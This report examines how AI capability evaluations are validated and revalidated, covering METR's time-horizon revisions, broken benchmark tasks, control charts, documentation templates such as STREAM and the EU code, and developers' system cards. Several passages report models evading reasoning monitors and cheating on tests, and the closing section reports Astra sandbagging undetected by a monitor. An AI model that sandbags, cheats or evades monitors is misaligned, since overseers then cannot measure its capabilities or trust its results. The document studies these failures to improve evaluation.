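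A new model needs a partial study even if its developer presents it as an update. According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A laboratory that searches for shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning might find fewer in the newer model and wrongly conclude that it cheats less. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to measure its detection rate again, using planted examples that resemble the new model's behaviour.

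Evidence of a leak can be ambiguous. About 15% of the tasks behind METR's time horizons are public. When METR left them out, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. The larger drop suggests memorisation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all the difference also came from a handful of long optimisation tasks, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 is generally strong. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can influence a result. A laboratory in this position should test the model on rewritten versions of the tasks before discarding the originals.

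The right response also depends on the intended use. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long people need for each task. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, but every variation changed their doubling time by less than 10%. Recording such a change would be enough for someone tracking the trend, but not for someone comparing a model with a 12-hour threshold, because a 10-hour horizon would become 13 to 15 hours.

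The expiry date makes the laboratory look for problems that nobody has reported. The laboratory can set the date by how fast models are approaching the end of the test's range. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a test whose longest tasks are four times the best model's horizon runs out of range in about six months. METR had less time than that with its own task suite, which its February progress report (METR (2026)) described as nearly saturated only a month after METR expanded it.

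### Bridging studies

After a change to the tasks or the scaffold, old scores are comparable with new ones only if the laboratory runs both versions of the evaluation on the same models (a bridging study).

METR carried one out when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on and some scoring contained errors. At the same time, it had moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, AISI's open-source framework.

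METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, but those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, so no single conversion factor could translate the old results into new ones. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

METR ran three models in all four combinations of software and tasks to separate their effects. The table gives the models' 50% horizons in minutes.

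| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Changing the tasks explains most of the increase in o3's time horizon from 94 to 119 minutes, although all the estimates here have wide intervals. The new tasks raised the horizon by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones. METR also concluded that the tasks explain most of the change for the models in general.

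METR also observed that most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. This is a weak test, as METR partly acknowledges, because those intervals account for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions have most of their tasks in common. Comparing success rates task by task is more sensitive. When METR did this for the change of software, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had scored significantly higher in Vivaria.

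Some of the 33 models in the original version could not be included because their developers had withdrawn them. A laboratory can avoid this problem by choosing bridging models whose weights it can store.

#### A bridging study for the example test

Suppose the example laboratory wants to give its scaffold a better memory. It runs three stored models, one weak, one average and one strong, on the 100 reporting tasks with both the old and new scaffolds, five times each. The scores rise by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.09. Run noise gives each difference a standard error of about 0.022, so the weak model may not have improved, while the strong one clearly has.

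The gain in score seems to grow with capability, so the laboratory has to retest any old model that it wants to compare with a new one. If all three scores had risen by about the same amount, it could have added that amount to its old results and increased their uncertainty instead. The laboratory also has to measure the effect of the token budget again, because a model that retains more information may make better use of extra tokens.

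Scores from before and after a change of grader are easier to make comparable, because this requires no new runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also calls for the same graders across versions, so the laboratory should use the new grader to re-mark the stored outputs behind every earlier score it still plans to use.

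### Errors present from the start

Some revisions correct mistakes that had been in the method since its first use. Revalidation triggers that respond only to changes will miss such mistakes.

#### METR's March 2026 correction

METR assumes that a model's probability of success on a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also subtracted *β*² from its measure of how well a curve fitted the results. This penalty favoured low values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat.

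A curve that is too flat can inflate a horizon. In a hypothetical case, a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and the test contains no longer tasks. If *β* is 1, the curve reaches 50% at 16 hours. If the penalty reduces *β* to 0.8, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at about 23 hours. For a weak model that fails most tasks, the same error makes the horizon too short.

According to METR, removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A model recorded at 10 hours could therefore have dropped to 8, which would have reversed a finding that it had reached a policy's 9-hour threshold.

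Retesting a stored model would not have exposed the mistake, because the same software would have produced the same wrong answer. The ceiling trigger might have, since it requires a second analysis. METR explains that Opus 4.6 was so close to the end of the task suite that its result depended unusually heavily on modelling assumptions. Reasonable alternative curves changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. Before testing any model, a laboratory can look for such problems by simulating results for a known horizon and checking whether the analysis recovers it.

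#### Broken tasks in public benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug could therefore have scored as low as 84%, or lower if some of the unaudited problems were also flawed. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked suspicious problems. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training.

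OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. This may help explain why McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on that benchmark from a larger token budget, since extra tokens don't help a model pass a faulty test. Epoch AI published a new version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, so scores from before and after the revision come from different tests. The standard requires a laboratory to repeat its verification as far as necessary when the issuing body revises a method, and an evaluator that uses FrontierMath could follow the same rule.

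A small audit can reveal errors this common. If 30% of tasks are broken, a random sample of 20 will contain six broken tasks on average, and the chance that it contains none is below 0.1%. If 16% are broken, that chance is still only about 3%. The reviewers also have to recognise the errors, which is harder. People had already screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so reading them again might not have been enough. Reviewers would probably find more errors if they were given strong models' answers that the grader had rejected and asked whether any were correct.

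| Revision | Effect on scores | Trigger that could have caught the problem |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Horizons changed by between −57% and +55% | Scores near the ceiling |
| METR's March 2026 correction | Recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20% | Scores near the ceiling, because of the second analysis |
| OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified | Correct solutions could fail on at least 82 of 500 problems | Scores near the ceiling; leaked tasks |
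| OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro | Results doubtful on about 220 of 731 tasks | Expiry date, because of the task audit |
| Epoch AI's corrected FrontierMath | Old and new scores not directly comparable | Expiry date, because of the task audit |

### Version numbers

Every score should carry the version number of the method that produced it. The example laboratory could raise the first digit after a full study, the second after a partial study, and the third after a change that it records without a study. Readers would then know that scores from versions 1.0 and 1.0.1 are comparable, that comparing 1.0 with 1.1 requires the bridging study, and that 2.0 may measure something else. METR's November 2026 update would count as a new major version under this rule because, according to Newsroom America, it added more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones.

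The version number has to cover the analysis as well as the tasks. METR lists the March correction in a dated log on its results page but kept the label Time Horizon 1.1 for the corrected results, so a reader who finds a horizon quoted without a date cannot tell whether it includes the correction. METR's records are otherwise a good model, because it keeps the version 1.0 results there beside the current ones and publishes its data and analysis code.

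A new version should not replace the verdicts reached under an old one without notice. If a correction is large enough to change an earlier verdict, the laboratory should disclose the change and notify anyone who relied on that verdict.

### A control chart for the reference model

Between validation studies, the laboratory can watch for drift by retesting its reference model. The example laboratory stores the weights on its own machines and runs the whole test every three months. The model scores 0.30 on average, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.016. The laboratory plots each new score on a control chart, a graph with limits three standard deviations on either side of the average:

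0.30 ± 3 × 0.016 = 0.252 and 0.348.

If the method hasn't changed and the errors are normally distributed, only about one score in 370 falls outside these limits. A rerun score of 0.36 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, so the laboratory suspends the method until it finds the cause.

The laboratory can begin by having the grader mark the stored outputs from the previous rerun again. If the marks differ, the grader has changed. If they don't, the laboratory can run the reference model in a restored copy of the old software. All results issued since the last normal rerun are in doubt. The method is approved only for showing that a model has reached the threshold, so upward drift is the dangerous kind. The stronger model that scored 0.60 had a lower limit of 0.513 before reviewers looked for shortcuts. If the drift had inflated its score by the same 0.06, the correct limit would be about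 0.45, below the threshold.

The limits also depend on how well the laboratory knows the average. If the average comes from a single earlier test, it is as uncertain as the new score, and about 3% of reruns will fall outside the limits by chance. Averaging ten earlier tests reduces this to about 0.4%. The standard deviation of 0.016 covers only variation between runs within a session, so the laboratory should widen the limits if scores vary more between sessions. With an additional standard deviation of 0.01 between sessions, the limits would be 0.243 and 0.357, and a score of 0.36 would still fall outside them.

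Small drifts are harder to detect. If something in the method began to add 0.03 to every score, a single rerun would have only a 13% chance of crossing a limit. Laboratories often add a second rule that also suspends the method if two out of three successive scores are more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side. In the example test, that means two scores above 0.332 or two below 0.268. Adding this rule raises the chance of detecting the drift within three reruns from about 34% to 54%, but also causes a few more false alarms.

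Problems that affect only new models will not appear on the chart. The stored model cannot learn tasks that leaked after its training, and it will not become better at recognising tests. A steady chart therefore doesn't replace the partial study for each new model.

### When models change faster than the method

Developers may produce new models faster than a laboratory can revalidate its method. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation that found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to METR, a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, even without any new validation. A laboratory that organised a comparison between several teams for every model would probably never catch up.

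Most changes require less work. For a new model, the example laboratory gets most of the figures it has to remeasure from the 500 runs it performs anyway. The main additional experiment is the budget check on the tuning tasks. The earlier results from the comparison between teams and the robustness trial still apply.

The laboratory can save more work by validating a range of conditions from the start. If it has shown that two providers give nearly the same scores, it can switch between them and only record the change. This takes more testing. In the robustness trial, the two providers differed by 0.01 with a standard error of 0.025, so the true difference could be as large as 0.06. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,800 runs instead of 800. The extra runs are worthwhile for settings that change often, such as the provider, but less so for scaffolds, since the next one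 may contain features nobody has anticipated.

The amount of revalidation can also depend on the stakes. VITAL, the framework for AI agents in drug development by Burugupalli and colleagues, gives each agent a base score for its autonomy and multiplies it by factors for reversibility, transparency and possible harm to patients. The result determines how much evidence the agent needs and what triggers revalidation. The reversibility factor is 1.5 for actions that are difficult to reverse and 1.0 for those that are easy to reverse. Burugupalli and colleagues call these numbers illustrative, and they apply to agents rather than to tests of agents, but the same principle applies to capability evaluations. A brief partial study could be enough for a score that only prompts further testing, but a score used to justify publishing a model's weights needs a more thorough study because nobody can recall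 the weights afterwards.

These measures reduce the work for most triggers. They help least with a new model generation, because a laboratory can try out providers and budgets in advance but not a model that doesn't exist yet. For example, METR (2026) could not get a robust result for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. When a partial study finds a problem like this, the laboratory has no validated method for that model until it solves the problem, and it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The developer would have to keep the stronger safeguards in place until then, which gives it a reason to let the laboratory test early versions of its models.

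## What evaluation cards, reporting checklists and the EU code ask for

Between April 2025 and June 2026, researchers published at least five templates for documenting AI evaluations, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers covers some of the same ground. None of them amounts to a validation dossier. Most are meant to make published scores easier to understand and compare, which takes less evidence than showing that a method is good enough for a particular decision.

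### What each template describes

The templates have confusingly similar names, but a completed form describes something different in each case.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that describes one model. After reviewing 68 papers on reporting problems, Dhar and colleagues wanted a summary that developers could write quickly and readers could find wherever they access the model. A card lists the languages and the kinds of input and output tested, then the model's score on each capability and safety benchmark, with the metric and the type of prompting. The example test would take up one line. The card also has room for outside risk assessments. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric or the prompting for any of its 13 capability scores, and the safety section stayed empty.

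*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes individual results. It identifies each score by up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a subset of its questions and a scoring rule. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of that benchmark, as published by one index. Software assembles most of each card from existing databases and then shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether other reports give a different one.

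*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) contains the template closest in subject to a dossier, because it describes a test independently of the model being tested. The researchers, who work at Meta, wrote 27 questions in five groups: who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable, valid and robust it is. They distinguish tests for developing, selecting, deploying and studying models, and note that these tests have conflicting priorities. For example, a development test should be fast, while a deployment test should err on the side of caution. Because the factsheet is descriptive, an evaluator can list possible sources of variation without measuring them.

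*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances of an evaluation and refers evaluators to other guidance for technical details of the method. Its card records who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published reports from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors.

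### The STREAM criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding template. It has 28 criteria in six groups, chosen in consultation with 23 experts. The criteria apply to each chemical or biological benchmark in a model report, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.

| Group | Criteria | What the report has to state |
|---|---|---|
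| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and the kind of attacker; which scores would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards switched on; the prompts, tools and budgets |
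| Performance | 3 | The main scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did and under what conditions, or why there is no human baseline and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have overturned it; a forecast; the time available before release; any disagreements |

Some criteria apply only to benchmarks with human graders, and others only to those with automatic graders. A reviewer gives a full point, half a point or no points for each criterion that applies. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark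 evaluations?* (2025) applied this standard to three developers' reports.

The criterion on ruling capabilities in or out includes a fictional example that is useful for a dossier. In it, a developer has a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. The developer decides in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because answering the questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that ability and would lead to more testing.

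The same approach could help the example laboratory, whose test cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Failure on tasks clearly easier than software research would be more informative than a middling score on hard tasks. The laboratory would still need its evidence on elicitation and concealment, and suitable tasks will become harder to find as models improve.

### What the EU code asks of evaluations

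The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code published in July 2025 gives them a way to comply, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as adequate for that purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them.

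Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is correct for the test as the evaluator ran it, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if others can obtain it under the same conditions. In the example test, the evidence on internal validity would include the grader check and the search for shortcuts. The comparison with 40 real research jobs is evidence on external validity, and the comparison between teams is evidence on reproducibility.

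The Code gives no numbers for these qualities. A developer could call the example test reproducible because the standard deviation between teams was only 0.03, and a regulator could object that 0.03 was enough to change the verdict. To settle this, they would need an acceptance criterion tied to the decision, which the dossier includes but the Code leaves to the developer.

The requirements on elicitation are more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them as requiring methods that are at least state of the art, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The means include computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, further training and prompts. By this standard, the example laboratory's token budget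 is hard to defend if a realistic attacker could pay for twice as many tokens, since the last doubling still raised the score by 0.03. The state of the art also advances, so a protocol that met the requirement during validation may fall short a year later.

Developers who sign the Code must also have qualified outside evaluators assess the model, unless they have shown that it is as safe as an earlier one or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should get, including the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the last of these to measure the effect of refusals.

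Signatories report their risk assessment to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, which they submit when they put a model on the market and update later. METR (2025) has turned the Code into an example safety framework for developers. Its evaluation sections cover the team's qualifications and resources, the choice of tests and how rigorously the team runs them. Separate sections cover the contents and updating of Model Reports. Because a Model Report concerns one model, a method used on four models would appear in four reports. A developer could describe the method briefly in each and refer to a single dossier for the evidence.

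### The templates compared with the dossier

The middle column of the table gives the requests that come closest to each part of the dossier.

| Part of the dossier | Closest request | What the dossier would add |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | STREAM: the capability and attacker; Eval Factsheets: the purpose; Audit Cards: the goal and context of use | The exact decision, and the uses the laboratory excludes |
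| Acceptance criteria | STREAM: which scores would rule a capability in or out | Minimum performance for the method, such as an uncertainty of at most 0.06 |
| Elicitation | STREAM and the EU code: prompts, tools, budgets and further training | The gain from the last doubling of the budget; the settings that failed |
| Repeatability | STREAM: the number of runs | Separate figures for variation within and between tasks |
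| Agreement between laboratories | Evaluation Cards: a flag where published scores differ; the EU code: reproducibility | A planned comparison on the same model and tasks |
| Bias | STREAM: a human baseline or another comparison | The difference from the reference and its uncertainty |
| Grader error | STREAM: agreement with human graders or another automatic one | Sensitivity, specificity and a corrected score |
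| Interference | Evaluation Cards: contamination, gaming and awareness; STREAM: refusals | The effect of each on the score |
| Working range | Evaluation Cards: a planned index of saturation | The lowest and highest usable results |
| Robustness | STREAM: results under other conditions | The effects of small changes that another team might make by accident |
| Uncertainty | STREAM: a confidence interval or similar measure | A budget that covers every known source |
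| Limitations | Audit Cards and STREAM: what the evidence cannot show | The likely size of each error, and the claims it forbids |
| Verdict | STREAM: a conclusion about the model | A conclusion about the method |
| Revalidation | Audit Cards: when the findings become obsolete and when to repeat the test; the EU code: updates to the Model Report | The experiments that each change requires |

The five templates overlap most with the dossier on elicitation, where an evaluator that had satisfied STREAM could reuse much of what it wrote. They overlap least on the acceptance criteria and the verdict, because an evaluator can complete any of the templates without deciding whether its method is good enough.

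Audit Cards asks for obsolescence criteria, which is a good start on revalidation. Staufer and colleagues give the examples of substantial further training, changes to the system's components and a new context of use, all of which concern the system under test. A laboratory would also have to cover changes to its own method, such as a new grader, and add a way to look for errors that were there from the start.

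### Full marks for a weak method

McCaslin and colleagues say that they assess the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as an outside reader has enough information to notice the flaws.

On the criterion for automatic graders, for example, an evaluator can get full credit for reporting how closely its grader agreed with human experts, or for saying that it didn't check and briefly explaining why. If the example laboratory had skipped the human marking because of a deadline and said so, it would have lost no points on this criterion, however many correct outputs its grader was rejecting. Its method would still have failed the dossier's acceptance criterion. Careful readers would know that nobody had checked the grader, but they could not work out how wrong the score was.

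STREAM's criterion on uncertainty leaves a similar gap. It requires an appropriate measure, such as a confidence interval, and generally lets the evaluator choose it. The example laboratory could meet the criterion with an interval that covers only run noise, and that interval would seem to clear the model.

The model answer that McCaslin and colleagues supply seems to have the same weakness. Their fictional model scores 47.3% on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. That interval extends 5.2 points on either side, which is what run-to-run variation alone would give:

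2 × 8.2/√10 = 5.2.

It therefore appears to leave out the choice of questions, the largest source of uncertainty in the example test.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so reviewers can work from a public document, without access to the model or the raw data, and are more likely to agree with one another. Its wording was clarified after five people used a draft to score two real reports. STREAM also aims not to require much more of safety teams than a rigorous evaluation already involves. A dossier can't keep to that limit, because comparing several teams and deliberately varying the scaffold are extra experiments. The two are best used together, because a STREAM score shows only whether readers have the information to judge an evaluation, and they still have to judge it themselves.

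### Commitments made before the run

The framework behind Evaluation Cards draws on 52 papers and covers the whole life of an evaluation, including what the evaluator decides before it starts. The cards themselves include only items likely to appear in published material. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before the run, pilot studies and fixes made during the run to linked records such as preregistrations. They argue that evaluators would not adopt a card full of fields for which no published information exists.

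This is sensible for a tool that has to process thousands of results, but it leaves out when the threshold was chosen, which is important. Two laboratories could both report a score of 0.42 and a threshold of 0.50, even if one deposited its threshold and decision rule with an outsider before the first run and the other chose them after seeing the score. Their cards could be identical in every field except the link to a preregistration.

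Reuel and colleagues also found that link in none of the records they collected. The databases they drew on may have had no place to record one, so this doesn't prove that nobody preregisters AI evaluations. But without the link, a reader of these cards cannot yet tell the two laboratories apart.

STREAM handles this better by requiring the report to state whether the evaluator set its score ranges before or after the run, and whether it registered its interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's statements unless they can see the registration or the third party confirms it, whereas a dossier would include the dated registration document.

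### An audit of public results

Reuel and colleagues also used their software to audit public reporting. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. The results came from common testing software, leaderboards and direct contributions.

The audit divided them into 50,461 entries, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings that Reuel and colleagues regard as the minimum for rerunning a test. For most benchmarks, the minimum is the temperature and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, it also includes the scaffold or testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. No agentic entry included the plan or the limits. Even a complete entry would contain much less than the method description in a dossier, since the minimum excludes details such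 as hardware and random seeds.

Documentation of the benchmarks looked even less complete, with a median of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. This is partly because many of the fields come from separate descriptions of benchmarks, and the software had matched a description to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no matched description, and its authors may have documented it thoroughly in a paper that the software did not use.

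For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. However, the audit does not account for sampling error, which can produce gaps of this size. If two laboratories each ran the example test only once per task, their scores would differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time, even if they used identical methods.

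These figures describe the public record, as Reuel and colleagues point out, and provide little direct evidence about frontier safety tests. An evaluator may have logged every setting without publishing it in a form the software could read. Private tests of dangerous capabilities would appear in the collection only if somebody had entered their results. The audit found that developers were rarely the only source of scores on safety benchmarks (0.8%, compared with 15.1% for agentic ones), but this is no reason to expect outside checks of tests with secret questions.

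The most relevant evidence comes from 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported. On average, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none. Differences in which models and benchmarks they reported can't explain this gap, since both groups covered the same pairs. But outsiders may be more likely to use software that records settings automatically, so the gap does not necessarily reflect a difference in care.

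### A card as the public summary of a dossier

A validation dossier would be too long for most readers, and parts of it would have to stay private. A card could give these readers the result and enough information to use it properly. The invented card below takes most of its fields from the existing templates and adds four that they lack.

| Field | Entry for the example test (invented) | Origin of the field |
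|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Autonomous software research test, version 1.0; 100 reporting tasks; mean success rate over five runs | Evaluation Cards |
| Model and access | Exact version; variant with negligible refusals | STREAM |
| Score | 0.42, with a 95% upper limit of 0.507 that covers runs, tasks, teams and grader | STREAM |
| Known bias | Too low: the last doubling of the token budget added 0.03 | New |
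| Verdict on the method | Fit to show that a model has reached 0.50; not fit to show that it is below 0.50 | New |
| Result for this model | Inconclusive | New |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit, scaffold and software version | Evaluation Cards |
| Evaluator | Name, relationship to the developer, payment and time allowed | Audit Cards |
| Commitments before the run | Date of the acceptance criteria and name of the outside holder | STREAM |
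| Supporting file | Version of the dossier, its digital fingerprint and who outside the laboratory has read it | New |

The verdict and the result should appear next to the score, so that nobody mistakes a score of 0.42 for a pass. Reuel and colleagues already provide a plain-language view for policymakers and a detailed view for researchers. In the plain-language view, the example card could read: "This test cannot show that the model is below the threshold."

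The digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later receives the dossier, even in confidence, can recompute the code to check whether the laboratory has altered the file since publishing the card. The card also names the outside readers, because a matching code doesn't show that the evidence is sound.

Machine-readable cards would also make corrections easier to pass on. When METR corrected its curve-fitting error in March 2026, the time horizons already quoted elsewhere did not change. If each had been on a card linked to a version of the method, software could have found every affected result and marked it for recalculation.

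## What system cards and evaluators' reports disclose

Without published dossiers, readers who want to know how much to trust a capability score have to search the documents that accompany a model. Developers publish system cards, which are long reports on the tests they ran before a release. Outside evaluators such as AISI and METR publish shorter reports on their own tests. Together these documents contain much of what a dossier would, but rarely all of it for any one test.

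### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM criteria to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed reports of the time. For most tests, two analysts independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. They and a third analyst then settled disagreements in meetings, occasionally by majority vote. Before finalising the ratings, the analysts invited the developers to object. All three analysts had helped write STREAM.

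OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of troubleshooting published protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

The developers left out different information. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals. The analysts recommended that developers copy one another's best practices. When each criterion was given the best rating that any report achieved, the three reports together fully satisfied 8 of 23 criteria and partly satisfied another 8. None met the remaining seven, so the developers had no example to copy for those. The seven included a sample question, full details of elicitation and a statement of which results would have overturned the developer's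 conclusion.

The o3 report also shows how a question format can hide an improvement. OpenAI had each model pick one correct answer to each virology question, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the questions, later tested both models on a harder version that required picking every correct answer and no wrong ones, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling, but readers of the report could have concluded that progress had stopped.

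The analysts' own comparison has a similar flaw. To show what human baselines add, they put expert scores beside Gemini's results, and Gemini appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests. On the virology test, however, the experts had answered a harder version than Gemini had. The analysts acknowledge this in the caption, but the chart still makes Gemini look better against the experts than it should.

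### OpenAI's biology tests in 2026

These ratings cover three reports from a few months of 2025. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is more informative about the same kind of test. It uses SecureBio's harder format and gives the number of questions and a threshold for each of the four tests for the High level, which concerns help for novices.

| Test | Questions | Experts compared | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
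|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Number not stated | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The thresholds partly fill one of the gaps from 2025. OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, but says laboratory studies with people could change this conclusion. It does not say what it would have concluded if only one or two scores had been above their thresholds. In guidance summarised by AISI, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators to be clear about which results would change the next step.

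The text on these four tests still contains no sample question, and OpenAI still describes elicitation only in general terms, as a variety of methods that included scaffolding and prompting "where relevant".

The text also gives no uncertainty for the four scores, though readers can estimate some of it. On the published protocols, the score with refusals counted as correct has a standard error of about 4.8 points from the choice of 108 questions. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is

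45.4 + 1.645 × 4.8 = 53.3%,

just below the threshold of 54%. But the threshold is itself an estimate, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists. With so few people, the true 80th percentile for such scientists could lie anywhere from the eighth-best score in the group to the best. This doesn't affect OpenAI's decision, because the company already applies the High safeguards. It would matter a great deal if a developer wanted to drop those safeguards on the strength of this test.

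The card also contains something close to an interlaboratory comparison. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on what appear to be the same virology questions and reported 57.8%. SecureBio excluded the questions that the model refused, whereas OpenAI's two scores count them as wrong and as right. The gap between those two scores implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding them gives

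55.78 / (1 − 0.0733) = 60.2%,

so the two organisations differed by about 2.4 points. Readers can calculate this only because both stated how they treated refusals.

### From 41 bugs to a conclusion about self-improvement

OpenAI also concluded that Astra does not reach the High level for AI self-improvement, but the published evidence for this is thinner. One test uses 41 real bugs from the company's research that took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. In six of the tasks, the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold. The text does not give the threshold, the number of attempts per bug, the tools or the token budget.

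A score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. If Astra had one attempt at each, and the bugs are a fair sample of those researchers encounter, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 88%. The model would therefore be clearly below a 90% threshold, but one more solved bug would have put it above an 80% threshold. Readers can't tell which situation applies.

Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish the bugs, but it hardly justifies withholding the threshold. Canada's AI safety institute, as summarised by AISI, argues for maximum transparency about methods while withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. A threshold score and a number of attempts fall into neither category.

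The card also gives a reason to be cautious about any low score. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

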